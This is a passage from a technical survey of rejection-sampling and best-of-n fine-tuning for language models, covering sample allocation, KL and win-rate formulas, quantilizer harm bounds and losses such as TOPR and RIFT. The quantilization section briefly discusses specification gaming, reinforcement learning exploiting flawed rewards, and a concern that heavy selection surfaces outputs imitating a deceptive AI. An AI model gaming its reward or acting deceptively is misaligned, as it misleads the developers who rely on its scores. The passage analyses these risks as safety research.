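The pilot limits how much the method can help on hard prompts. With eight pilot draws, 85% of the prompts with a 2% success rate show no success, so the formula treats them as impossible. With 32 draws, 52% still show none. When Yao and colleagues enlarged the pilot, the budget moved towards harder prompts, probably for this reason.

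The mathematics tests of GVM used RAFT++, a version of RAFT that makes several updates per batch and corrects for the model's drift as it does so. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, RAFT++ with GVM reached the same accuracy as RAFT++ alone in about half as many updates with 8 samples per prompt, and in about a quarter as many with 32. GVM also raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the final average was about 49.1% with or without GVM.

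The speed-up looks smaller when counted in samples. The pilot used as many samples per prompt as the main stage did on average, so halving the number of updates doesn't halve the number of samples. The runs with and without GVM also used different limits on the size of an update, which may account for part of the gain. But Yao and colleagues did not change the limit for GRPO, and GVM still improved it on the smaller model, from 38.1% to 40.4%.

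*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also minimises gradient variance but arrives at a very different allocation. It studies methods that compare samples within a group, such as RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each sample with the average of the others. Under the paper's assumptions, the variance for a prompt with success rate p and n draws is proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1), so the best number of draws beyond the first is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A prompt with an 80% success rate therefore gets nearly three times as many of these extra draws as one with a 2% rate, whereas GVM-RAFT gives the 2% prompt more than three times as many draws as the 80% prompt.

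Both calculations are correct. GVM-RAFT gives every prompt equal weight however few solutions it has, which makes hard prompts noisy. Group comparison gives very hard prompts almost no weight, so they add little noise. The right allocation therefore depends on the training method. Low variance doesn't mean that the model has learned to solve a prompt, since a prompt it never solves has no variance at all. A developer who mainly wants new solutions to hard problems may not want to minimise variance. Nguyen and colleagues also avoid pilot draws by predicting success rates from earlier results on similar prompts, and they report better results than with equal allocation on several benchmarks.

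Other methods from 2026 control more than the number of draws per prompt. In tasks with several turns, such as calling a series of tools, *TRACE* (2026) starts new attempts from partial ones whose outcomes are likely to be mixed, instead of always starting over. With the same budget, it was more accurate than uniform sampling on mathematics, multi-step question answering and function calling. *CERO* (2026) also divides the total budget across the stages of training, since a draw used early is no longer available once the model has improved.

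### Imitation and reinforcement learning, sample for sample

At a 5% success rate, positive-only training discards 19 samples out of 20, but in one comparison it needed about as many samples as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update and trains a second network to predict scores. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla et al., 2024) compared PPO with expert iteration, which drew 96 samples per question before training on the correct ones. PPO drew 4 per question and updated the model after every 1,024 samples. Expert iteration had the highest accuracy throughout, with PPO close behind, and both needed at most around a million samples starting from a pretrained model. The researchers had not expected the two methods to need similar numbers of samples. They explain that similarity by PPO's limited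 exploration: it hardly went beyond the solutions that a fine-tuned model could already produce, so its more frequent updates gained it little.

In the same year, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) reported an eight-fold gain in efficiency from reinforcement learning that also uses wrong solutions. A year later, Yao and colleagues found a much smaller difference, though in final accuracy rather than efficiency. GRPO, which uses wrong solutions, averaged 38.1% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 36.4% for positive-only RAFT++. On the 7-billion-parameter model, both averaged 49.1%. Wrong solutions may still speed up training without changing the final accuracy. On the smaller model, GVM's better allocation of draws raised the accuracy of either method by more than the 1.7-point gap between them.

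### What the base model must already be able to do

If a prompt x has success rate p(x), getting one good output for it takes 1/p(x) draws on average. A few very hard prompts can therefore account for most of the draws. If a model solves 99 prompts half the time and one prompt once in a thousand attempts, its average success rate is almost 50%, but it needs an average of about 12 draws per prompt, and the hard prompt accounts for over 80% of the total.

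Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, built a formal theory around the same dependence. They studied training without any outside check, using the base model's own log-probability for an output as the utility. The procedure draws N outputs per prompt, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes on it. They call this sharpening, because it concentrates the model on outputs that it already rates highly but seldom writes. The number of samples needed depends on coverage, which is how much probability the base model already puts on the best outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that, when coverage is good, no method in their framework that draws a fixed number of samples per prompt does substantially better in the worst case. A variant that adapts the number of draws can beat that limit, which is a theoretical argument for drawing more samples for some prompts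 than for others.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a loop with an outside check, because an answer key adds information that the model doesn't have. The loop still depends on coverage, since a check can only approve outputs that the model writes. Huang and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning can get around poor coverage if it deliberately explores outputs that the base model rarely produces. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily do this, and it didn't in the PPO runs of Havrilla and colleagues. If the success rate on a prompt is near zero, drawing another thousand samples is likely to help less than a hint, an easier version of the problem or a better base model.

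### Temperature and the age of the sampling model

Sampling temperature, T, controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest tokens. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so values below 1 make the likeliest tokens even more likely. Suppose a solution involves 50 decisions with two options each, the model picks the right one 98% of the time, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. The solution succeeds 36% of the time at T = 1 and 83% of the time at T = 0.7. But if the model gives the right option only a 40% chance at a crucial step, lowering T to 0.7 reduces that to 36%. A low temperature therefore gives more correct samples on prompts where the model favours the right options, and fewer where it favours a wrong one at a crucial step.

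At temperature 0, a model always takes its most likely token and writes the same solution every time, so drawing more samples adds nothing. Yao and colleagues criticise STaR for sampling this way, because prompts of different difficulty then enter the training set very unevenly. Havrilla and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for expert iteration and 0.7 for PPO, but they did not present these settings as a test of temperature. A developer could start at 1.0, which samples from the model's actual distribution, and compare the number of prompts solved at a few other values. The total number of correct samples is a worse guide, because extra solutions to easy prompts can raise it.

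How often to update the sampling model is a similar choice. Drawing a large batch from one fixed model is simple and efficient, and old samples are fairly safe for positive-only training because a correct solution stays correct however much the model changes. But a newer model may find solutions that the old one couldn't. If its success rate on a hard prompt has risen from 2% to 10%, getting a correct sample takes 10 draws on average instead of 50.

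Fresh samples matter more for policy-gradient methods, because their updates assume that the samples come from the current model. These methods can correct for small differences between the current model and the one that generated the samples by comparing each token's probability under the two. Yang and colleagues warn that these corrections become unreliable when the two models differ a lot, and that old samples may not contain the current model's behaviour at all. Samples can also be outdated by accident. In many systems a separate program generates them, and Verma notes that if it doesn't receive the new weights after each update, it keeps sampling from an outdated model without any error message.

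## The selection rule and how far it moves the model

Each selection rule defines a target distribution over outputs, which the model would reproduce if training fitted the selected samples perfectly. A developer can work out from the rule alone how far this target is from the base model, how often its outputs have higher utility than the base model's, and how much it could amplify a flaw that the utility doesn't penalize.

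### Three rules and their targets

Let p₀(y | x) be the base model's probability of writing output y for prompt x, and let A be the probability that an output from the base model passes a check. A pass/fail filter keeps every output that passes and drops the rest, so it aims at

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) / A if y passes, and 0 if y fails.

The filtered model is the base model restricted to its correct solutions. If the base model solves the ticket problem three times in eight, the filtered model always solves it, and it writes each correct solution 8/3 times as often as the base model does. The proportions among correct solutions stay the same, so if the base model used one correct method twice as often as another, the filtered model does too.

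Best-of-n draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest utility. Let F(y) be the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than y, so that F is 0.9 for an output at the 90th percentile. For y to win, one of the n draws must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower. If there are no ties, the target is therefore

pₙ(y | x) = n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · p₀(y | x).

With n = 4, the best outputs become almost four times as likely as before. A median output becomes half as likely, and one at the 10th percentile becomes 1/250 as likely.

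Exponential weighting keeps every sample but makes the better ones count for more. A sample with utility r gets a weight proportional to exp(r/β), where a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. The target is

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose three samples score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 1 they get 39%, 35% and 26% of the weight, and with β = 0.1 they get 72%, 27% and 1%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β aims at the same distribution.

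### Binary, graded and noisy scores

When the check is reliable and only marks outputs right or wrong, a filter is the natural choice. Best-of-n has the same target as the filter, whatever n is, if the developer picks at random among the passing samples and skips any prompt that has none. A larger n only means that fewer prompts get skipped. Exponential weighting still gives some weight to samples that fail the check. If 5% of the base model's outputs pass, 74% of the target model's outputs pass with β = 0.25 and 99.9% with β = 0.1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this target approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero.

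Filtering on graded scores requires a threshold, and a single threshold may keep almost every sample on easy prompts and none on hard ones. Best-of-n avoids this by comparing samples for the same prompt. It uses only the order of their scores, so multiplying all the scores by ten makes no difference. This suits a translation metric whose rankings are more reliable than its scores. However, best-of-n always keeps a sample, even when all n are poor, so a developer may want to add a minimum score.

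Exponential weights depend on the size of the differences between scores, which helps when those sizes are meaningful, as with the running time of a program. But multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so β needs retuning whenever the scale changes. With a noisy score, a small n or a large β is safer, because the highest score among many draws is more likely to be due to luck.

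### What a filter costs

The filtered model makes every output it can write 1/A times as likely as the base model does. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it is simply

KL(p* ‖ p₀) = −ln A.

At a pass probability of 50%, the filter moves the model by 0.69 nats. At 5% it moves the model by 3.0 nats, and at 0.5% by 5.3. The developer doesn't choose these distances directly, since they depend on the prompt. The filter moves the model furthest on the prompts where the model fails most.

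No other distribution that always passes is closer to the base model. For any distribution q that puts all its probability on passing outputs,

KL(q ‖ p₀) = KL(q ‖ p*) − ln A,

and KL(q ‖ p*) is zero only when q is the filtered model. Dymetman points out that reinforcement learning on a pass/fail score, without a KL penalty, has no such preference. A model that repeats one correct solution forever gets the same perfect score as one that keeps the base model's variety. Fine-tuning on filtered samples does aim at the filtered model, because with unlimited data the loss is lowest when the two distributions match, although real runs tend to end up with less variety.

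A developer who doesn't know A can still estimate how far selection moves the model. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) consider drawing outputs until one passes. If the first pass comes on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first draw passes, and it equals −ln A on average. A single estimate is very noisy, but averaging over many prompts gives the average shift for the set.

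### What best-of-n costs

The probability ratio for best-of-n is n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, so its KL divergence is

ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln F over the winners).

For a random output of the base model, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 if there are no ties. The winner's F is then the largest of n such numbers, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. This gives

KL(pₙ ‖ p₀) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

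The KL divergence from the original model is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, and 3.17 for n = 64. Unlike a filter's divergence, it has the same formula for every prompt.

The win rate is the probability that an output from the trained model scores higher than a fresh output from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. If we draw n + 1 outputs from the base model and set one aside as the fresh sample, each is equally likely to score highest. The fresh sample therefore beats the best of the other n with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4 and 98.5% for n = 64.

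The KL formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had used it as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues show this using a model with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-n picks the good output unless all n draws are bad, so the good output's probability rises to 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Because that is less than double the original probability, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. At n = 64 the formula gives 3.17. Ties also reduce the win rate, which approaches 75% in this example rather than 100%, because half the fresh samples are also good and tie.

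The formula assumes that scores vary continuously, so different samples never tie. When the model often produces the same output, the copies have the same score and selection can't separate them. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely output. The formula is therefore accurate when repeated samples are almost never identical, as with long solutions. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", they found it noticeably too high at n = 20.

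The base model's probability for the winning output gives another bound. If this probability is ε, best-of-n can't produce that output more often than the output appears among n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The divergence is therefore at most the average of

ln[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε]

over the winners. In the example with two outputs this quickly approaches the correct limit of 0.69. For long outputs it is almost ln n, so the usual formula is the better guide there.

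Tied scores have a similar effect even if no two texts are the same. Suppose a pass/fail utility has a 5% pass rate, and best-of-16 keeps a random sample when nothing passes. The target distribution then passes only 56% of the time, and its KL divergence from the model that generated the samples is 1.0 nats, well below the 1.84 nats given by the formula.

### Why best-of-n is close to optimal

Some rule must give the highest possible win rate for a given KL cost. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found it by rewriting the win rate. An output y beats a fresh base sample with probability F(y), so the win rate is just the average of F over the trained model's outputs. Maximising it within a KL limit is the same problem as maximising any other score within a KL limit, and the solution is exponential weighting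 with F as the score:

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(c · F(y)).

The constant c plays the role of 1/β. Its win rate and cost are

win rate = 1/(1 − e⁻ᶜ) − 1/c,

KL = c · (win rate) − ln[(eᶜ − 1)/c].

Best-of-n weights outputs by F to the power n − 1, or exp((n − 1) · ln F). Near the top of the range, where most winners are, ln F is close to F − 1, so the weights are almost exponential in F and the two rules have almost the same win rate. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal rule wins about 67.6% at the same KL divergence of 0.19 nats. At n = 4 the win rates are 80.0% and 80.4%, and at n = 16 they differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

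A filter that keeps the top-scoring fraction A of outputs has a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. The outputs it keeps beat everything below the threshold and, on average, half of what lies above it, so its win rate is 1 − A/2. To match best-of-4's KL divergence of 0.64 nats, the filter would keep the top 53% of outputs, and its win rate would be 73.5%.

Drawing until an output reaches the top quarter takes four draws on average, the same number as best-of-4, and gives a win rate of 87.5%. The filter moves the model further from the base model, with a KL divergence of 1.39 nats instead of 0.64, but it may be the better choice if sampling takes a lot of compute and the larger shift is acceptable. Beirami and colleagues recommend best-of-n for its balance of win rate and KL, and the threshold for raising the score on a fixed computing budget.

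The optimality result covers only win rate, which counts a narrow win over the base model's solution the same as a wide one. KL divergence is also an incomplete measure of change. In experiments on dialogue and summarisation, Gui and colleagues found that some preference-training methods nearly doubled the average length of responses, and the estimated KL did not reliably show it. Best-of-n at a comparable win rate changed the length much less.

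### What repetition does

Suppose training fits each round's target exactly. After one round of best-of-n, the probability that an output scores no higher than y is F(y)ⁿ, because all n draws must score that low. The next round draws from this new distribution, so the probability becomes (F(y)ⁿ)ⁿ, or F(y) to the power n². Training for t rounds of best-of-n therefore produces the same model as one round of best-of-nᵗ.

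Three rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-64, but they need only 12 draws per prompt instead of 64 because each round starts from a model that already has the earlier gains. The divergence from the base model is 0.64 nats after one round, 1.84 after two and 3.17 after three. If the developer compares each model only with the previous one, every round shows a divergence of 0.64 nats. These add up to 1.91, well short of 3.17, so the developer should always measure divergence from the base model.

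Real training moves the model less than this calculation predicts. One winner per prompt gives very little information about a whole distribution, so the network has to infer the rest from what it learns on other prompts. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the best of eight samples and saw only a marginal improvement. The calculation is better understood as showing how quickly the effect of repeated selection can build up than as a forecast for a particular run.

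With a pass/fail filter, by contrast, only the first round moves the model, provided that training reproduces the filtered distribution exactly. Every output for the training prompts then passes, so filtering again changes nothing. The KL divergence from the original model stays at −ln A, where A is the original model's pass rate.

In practice, the model still fails sometimes after a first round, so a second round on the same prompts can bring it closer to the filtered model. Gains beyond that have to come from generalisation across prompts. If the model failed all 64 attempts at a problem in the first round, it can only start solving that problem because of what it learned from other problems. The next round can then train on its first correct solution.

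Raising the threshold also lets a filter keep moving the model, as ReST did with translation scores. Keeping the top quarter of outputs, then the top quarter of the new model's outputs, selects the top sixteenth of the base model's outputs. In this case the KL divergences add exactly, at 1.39 nats per round.

Applying exponential weights repeatedly with a fixed utility multiplies the weights, so t rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/t. With a pass/fail score, each round multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). If the initial pass rate is 5% and β = 1, the target distribution's pass rate is 13% after one round and 51% after three.

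### A limit on harm that the utility misses

A program can pass all its tests and still do something the tests don't check, such as copying user data to an outside server. Jessica Taylor studied a general version of this problem, in which a system chooses actions by a utility that leaves out something its operators care about. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes her proposal, the quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best one. For a generative model, this means choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base model's outputs.

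No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Let h(y) be any harm, with h never below zero. Then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · (expected harm of the base model).

If one output in 1,000 from the base model copies user data, at most 1% of outputs from the top tenth do so. The rate reaches 1% only if every harmful output scores in the top tenth, and it stays at 0.1% if the harm is unrelated to the score. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know about the harm or can't detect it.

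Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A rule that makes some output more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if all the harm were in that output. Under this cap, a rule maximizes expected utility by giving the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, since the broader idea of staying close to a safe policy is already common. The commenter also suggests taking the best of N samples as a simpler method that is almost as good.

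The same kind of limit does hold for best-of-n. Its winner is one of n draws from the base model, so the harm of the winner can't exceed the total harm of all n draws, which is n times the base model's harm on average. This gives

expected harm of best-of-n ≤ n · (expected harm of the base model).

The argument doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds even if the utility is badly wrong or full of ties. After t exact rounds, the limit on the increase is a factor of nᵗ. If the harm rate starts at one in 1,000, three rounds of best-of-4 could raise it to as much as 6.4%. After five rounds the factor is 1,024, which puts the limit above 100%, so it no longer constrains the harm rate.

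For a pass/fail filter, the factor is 1/A, which is 20 on a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time. It stays at 20 when the developer repeats the same filter, but it multiplies when the threshold rises.

A limit on KL divergence alone protects much less against rare harms. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the original model, and it keeps a harm that occurs in one in 1,000 of that model's outputs below 6.4%. Another distribution with the same divergence could produce the harm 56% of the time if almost all of its change from the original model went toward making harmful outputs more likely.

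### What the limit assumes

The safety of selection depends on the base distribution. MIRI's examples use actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. *When to use quantilization* justifies trusting such a distribution on the grounds that a teacher may forget to mention a mistake but shouldn't often make it. A model's own samples deserve less trust, because its training data includes bad behaviour as well as good. The online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the concern that a search through many samples will reach unlikely outputs in which the model imitates something other than a careful human, such as a deceptive AI. One reply to the post describes an unsafe base distribution as a bigger problem than the safety lost through selection.

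The average harm also has to be small and known. According to another reply, the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm of an action is unbounded. Strictly, the inequality needs only a finite average, but the objection matters in practice because if one output in a million could be catastrophic, reading a few thousand harmless samples provides almost no information about that average.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found another weakness when the utility misses benefits as well as harms. Suppose the top-scoring 10% of outputs each do 9 units of unmeasured harm, and the other 90% each do 1 unit of unmeasured good. The base model seems harmless because its average is zero, but a rule that keeps only the top 10% does 9 units of harm every time. Carey proves that a weaker guarantee holds if the unmeasured good has a known maximum, but that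 there is no guarantee if the good is unbounded. To use the original bound, a developer has to count harms without subtracting benefits.

Choosing separately at every step of a long task quickly weakens the limit. If an agent takes ten steps and uses best-of-4 at each one, a particular sequence of actions can become 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely. If it instead scores four complete attempts and keeps the best one, the factor is at most 4. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decision problems with many steps, but it has to assume that costs are independent.

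*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also questions whether the method is worth the computing it requires. Taking the best of 64 samples takes 64 times the computing but provides only six bits of selection, since 64 is 2⁶. A reply suggests training a second model on the filtered data, which is the method described here. The extra sampling then happens during training, and afterwards the model needs only one draw per answer. However, the bound applies to the target distribution and not to the trained network, which can generalise from a few selected samples in ways that make an output more than n times as likely as under the original model.

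Carey trained networks to imitate only the highest-reward attempts at three simulated control tasks and games, although the attempts came from human players rather than a model. In each task, the stated reward differed from the real goal. For example, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward when the goal was to move forward without falling. These networks did better on the real goal than reinforcement learning on the stated reward, which exploited the error in every task. Compared with imitating all the attempts, selection helped substantially only for the hopping robot, when it kept the top 1%. It did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task to satisfy the conditions of the guarantee. Selection can therefore avoid the worst exploits without improving on the base distribution, and the theorem only limits the harm.

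### The rules compared

The table assumes an exact fit and no ties within the ranking. The "Top 1/n" filter keeps the top 1/n of the base model's outputs. The exponential rows weight outputs by exp(c · F), with c chosen to give the same KL divergence as best-of-n. Their harm factor, c/(1 − e⁻ᶜ), is the weight of the best output after rescaling.

| Rule | KL cost (nats) | Win rate against the base model | Expected harm at most |
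|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, one round | 0.64 | 80.0% | 4 times the base |
| Top 1/4 | 1.39 | 87.5% | 4 times |
| Exponential, c = 4.9 | 0.64 | 80.4% | 5.0 times |
| Best-of-16, or best-of-4 twice | 1.84 | 94.1% | 16 times |
| Top 1/16 | 2.77 | 96.9% | 16 times |
| Exponential, c = 17.0 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 17.0 times |
| Best-of-64, or best-of-4 three times | 3.17 | 98.5% | 64 times |
| Top 1/64 | 4.16 | 99.2% | 64 times |
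| Exponential, c = 65.0 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 65.0 times |

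## Training on the selected samples: losses and stability

Each round has a limited number of samples and training steps, so fine-tuning only approximates the target distribution. The choice of loss affects how close it gets and whether training stays stable.

### Deriving the loss

The fine-tuning loss comes from the EM lower bound on the probability of a good output (O = 1). With a pass/fail check, p(O = 1 | x, y) is 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest, so the model's pass rate on prompt x is

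p(O = 1 | x) = Σ p(y | x) · p(O = 1 | x, y), summed over all outputs y.

A language model has far too many possible outputs to compute this sum. Singh and colleagues instead rewrite it as an average over another distribution q, then move the logarithm inside the average:

log p(O = 1 | x) = log E_q[p(O = 1 | x, y) · p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

≥ E_q[log(p(O = 1 | x, y) · p(y | x) / q(y | x))].

The second line follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For 1 and 0.25, the logarithm of the average is −0.47 and the average of the logarithms is −0.69.

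The gap between the two sides is KL(q ‖ q*), where q* is the reweighted model. The expectation step, or E-step, closes the gap by setting q to q*. For a pass/fail check, q* is the filtered model, and drawing samples and discarding the failures approximates the E-step.

The maximisation step (M-step) is fine-tuning on the selected samples, because when q is fixed, E_q[log p(y | x)] is the only term in the bound that depends on the model.

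After an exact E-step, the bound equals the true log pass rate. The M-step then raises the bound, and the log pass rate can't be below it. So neither can fall from one round to the next. With many prompts, this holds only for the average over prompts, so the pass rate on a single prompt can still drop.

### What the guarantee covers

The loss that Singh and colleagues use differs slightly from the one in the derivation. They minimise the average of

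−r(x, y) · log p(y | x)

over the model's samples, without rescaling the weights for each prompt, so easy prompts count for more.

This version also has a guarantee, but for the average score. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Setting u to the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's gives, for scores that are never negative,

new average score ≥ old average score + E_old[r · log(p_new / p_old)].

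The last term is the improvement in the fine-tuning objective, so improving that objective raises the average score by at least as much. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality to justify fine-tuning on positive samples.

An update can improve one version of the objective and worsen the other. Suppose it raises the pass rate on one prompt from 80% to 90% and lowers it on another from 10% to 5%, with the probabilities of all correct solutions to the same prompt changing in proportion. The average pass rate rises from 45% to 47.5%, and the unscaled objective improves. The version that weights prompts equally gets much worse, because halving a pass rate lowers its logarithm by 0.69 nats, while the other prompt gains only 0.12. Singh and colleagues keep at most 10 solutions per problem, which makes the weights more equal. With their 32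 draws per mathematics problem, the cap reduces the easy prompt's weight from eight times the hard one's to about three times.

Real training departs from the exact version in several ways:

- The model can get worse at a prompt with no correct sample without any penalty.
- Singh and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 likeliest tokens, while the derivation assumes samples from the model's unmodified distribution.
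- The network can improve the loss on the selected samples without improving it over everything the model might write.

The guarantee also covers only the training prompts and the measured score. Singh and colleagues use a separate validation set to decide when to stop fine-tuning in each round.

### Why rejected samples can destabilise training

A probability can't exceed 1, so the log-probability of a selected sample can't exceed 0. The loss in positive-only training is therefore bounded below, and the gradient from a sample shrinks as the model learns to reproduce it.

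A rejected sample with a score of −1 adds log p(y | x) to the loss, which has no minimum. Cutting a wrong solution's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ lowers the loss by 23 nats. Raising a correct solution's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 lowers it by the same amount, although only the second change makes the model noticeably better. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by suppressing outputs that the model already almost never writes.

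In *RIFT* (reward-informed fine-tuning), Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this as an exploding gradient, since the derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p. But training changes the probability through logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into token probabilities. For a single token, this conversion cancels the 1/p, so the gradient on the token's logit has size 1 − p. It never exceeds 1, but it stays close to 1 however unlikely the token becomes. Le Roux and colleagues describe the result as logits heading towards minus infinity. Because all outputs share the same weights, this eventually damages good outputs too.

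The problem arises when training reuses old samples for many updates, because wrong solutions stay in the data after the model has stopped writing them. If the model draws a fresh batch before every update, a wrong solution with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ almost never appears, so training doesn't push its probability any lower.

One remedy is to add a constant to all the scores so that none is negative. If the scores are +1 and −1, adding 1 makes them 2 and 0, so the model again trains only on the positive samples. Le Roux and colleagues argue that the other common remedies, such as stopping early or adding a KL penalty, also work by partly ignoring the rejected samples.

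### TOPR: reducing the push as a sample becomes unlikely

TOPR, the method of Le Roux and colleagues, treats selected and rejected samples differently. Selected samples get ordinary fine-tuning. For a rejected sample, TOPR multiplies the push by

min(1, current probability / probability under the model that generated the sample).

This ratio is an importance weight, a correction for training on samples from a different model. The push starts at full strength and approaches zero as the sample becomes less likely. PPO, with its usual limit of 0.2, instead stops pushing down a sample abruptly once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

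| Rejected sample's probability, relative to when the model drew it | Push without protection | PPO | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

Le Roux and colleagues prove that the TOPR objective has a finite maximum, and that it no longer has one if the weight on rejected samples is given any minimum above zero.

"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" tested its method, TOPR, on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, then trained once on that fixed collection. Reinforce, the simplest policy gradient method, improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs were degenerate. PPO made little progress because most samples soon passed its clipping limit and stopped contributing to the gradient. DPO (direct preference optimisation),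 which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, did better but finished well below TOPR. Training only on positive samples was stable, as the theory predicts, but much less accurate than TOPR. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the base model's single-attempt accuracy.

The balance between correct and wrong samples mattered a great deal. Accuracy was highest when correct samples had 10–20% of the total weight, and it fell clearly once they had more than half. To change the balance without drawing new samples, a developer can subtract a constant c from the scores. If a fraction s of the samples are correct, their share of the weight becomes

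s(1 − c) / [1 + (1 − 2s)c].

If half the samples are correct and c = 0.8, each correct sample has a weight of 0.2 and each wrong one has a weight of 1.8, so correct samples have 10% of the total weight.

Choosing different samples worked slightly better than reweighting them. In a multi-round experiment, Le Roux and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen wrong solutions. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they picked samples uniformly. The method helped less in early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarcer.

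In the standard setup, the cap on the importance weight made less difference than the theory might suggest. Uncapped weights performed as well as TOPR, partly because the training software limited the size of each gradient. When the researchers loosened that limit and made 60% of the samples wrong, training with uncapped weights raised the share of bad outputs from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the base model.

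### RIFT: a linear penalty

For rejected samples, RIFT replaces the log-probability with the probability itself. A rejected sample has a negative score r and adds −r · p(y | x) to the loss. This term is never below zero, so the loss can't fall without limit.

Liu and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem and gave correct ones +1 and wrong ones −0.2. Their main comparison is with positive-only training on the correct solutions. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was as follows:

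| Model and training problems | Before training | Positive-only | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5% | 25.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0% | 45.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5% | 42.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5% | 35.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0% | 45.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5% | 39.0% | 42.9% |

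These gains may come from a difference in learning rates rather than from the rejected samples. Liu and colleagues trained the positive-only models at five times RIFT's learning rate, and a high rate can damage a model on its own. This may explain the low score of 25.6% in the first row, since the same model reached 35.9% with positive-only training on different problems.

The formula also suggests the rejected samples had little effect. Its gradient is the usual one multiplied by p(y | x), which is tiny for a long output. If a solution has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9 each, the whole solution has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so its gradient is practically zero. TOPR avoids this by dividing by the sample's original probability, so the multiplier starts at 1. RIFT's penalty could only matter if the code applied it to single tokens or to an average over tokens. Changing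 the wrong solutions' score from −0.2 to −0.5 or −0.8 hardly affected accuracy, which was 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but a penalty that did almost nothing would also explain it.

RIFT's largest reported gain, 19.1 points in pass@8, is probably a mistake. All seven positive-only scores used to calculate it are identical to another model's scores in the paper's table of average accuracy.

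The experiments show that a loss with a minimum doesn't guarantee improvement. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, positive-only training reduced average accuracy from 43.0% to 37.9%.

### RAFT, GRPO and Reinforce compared

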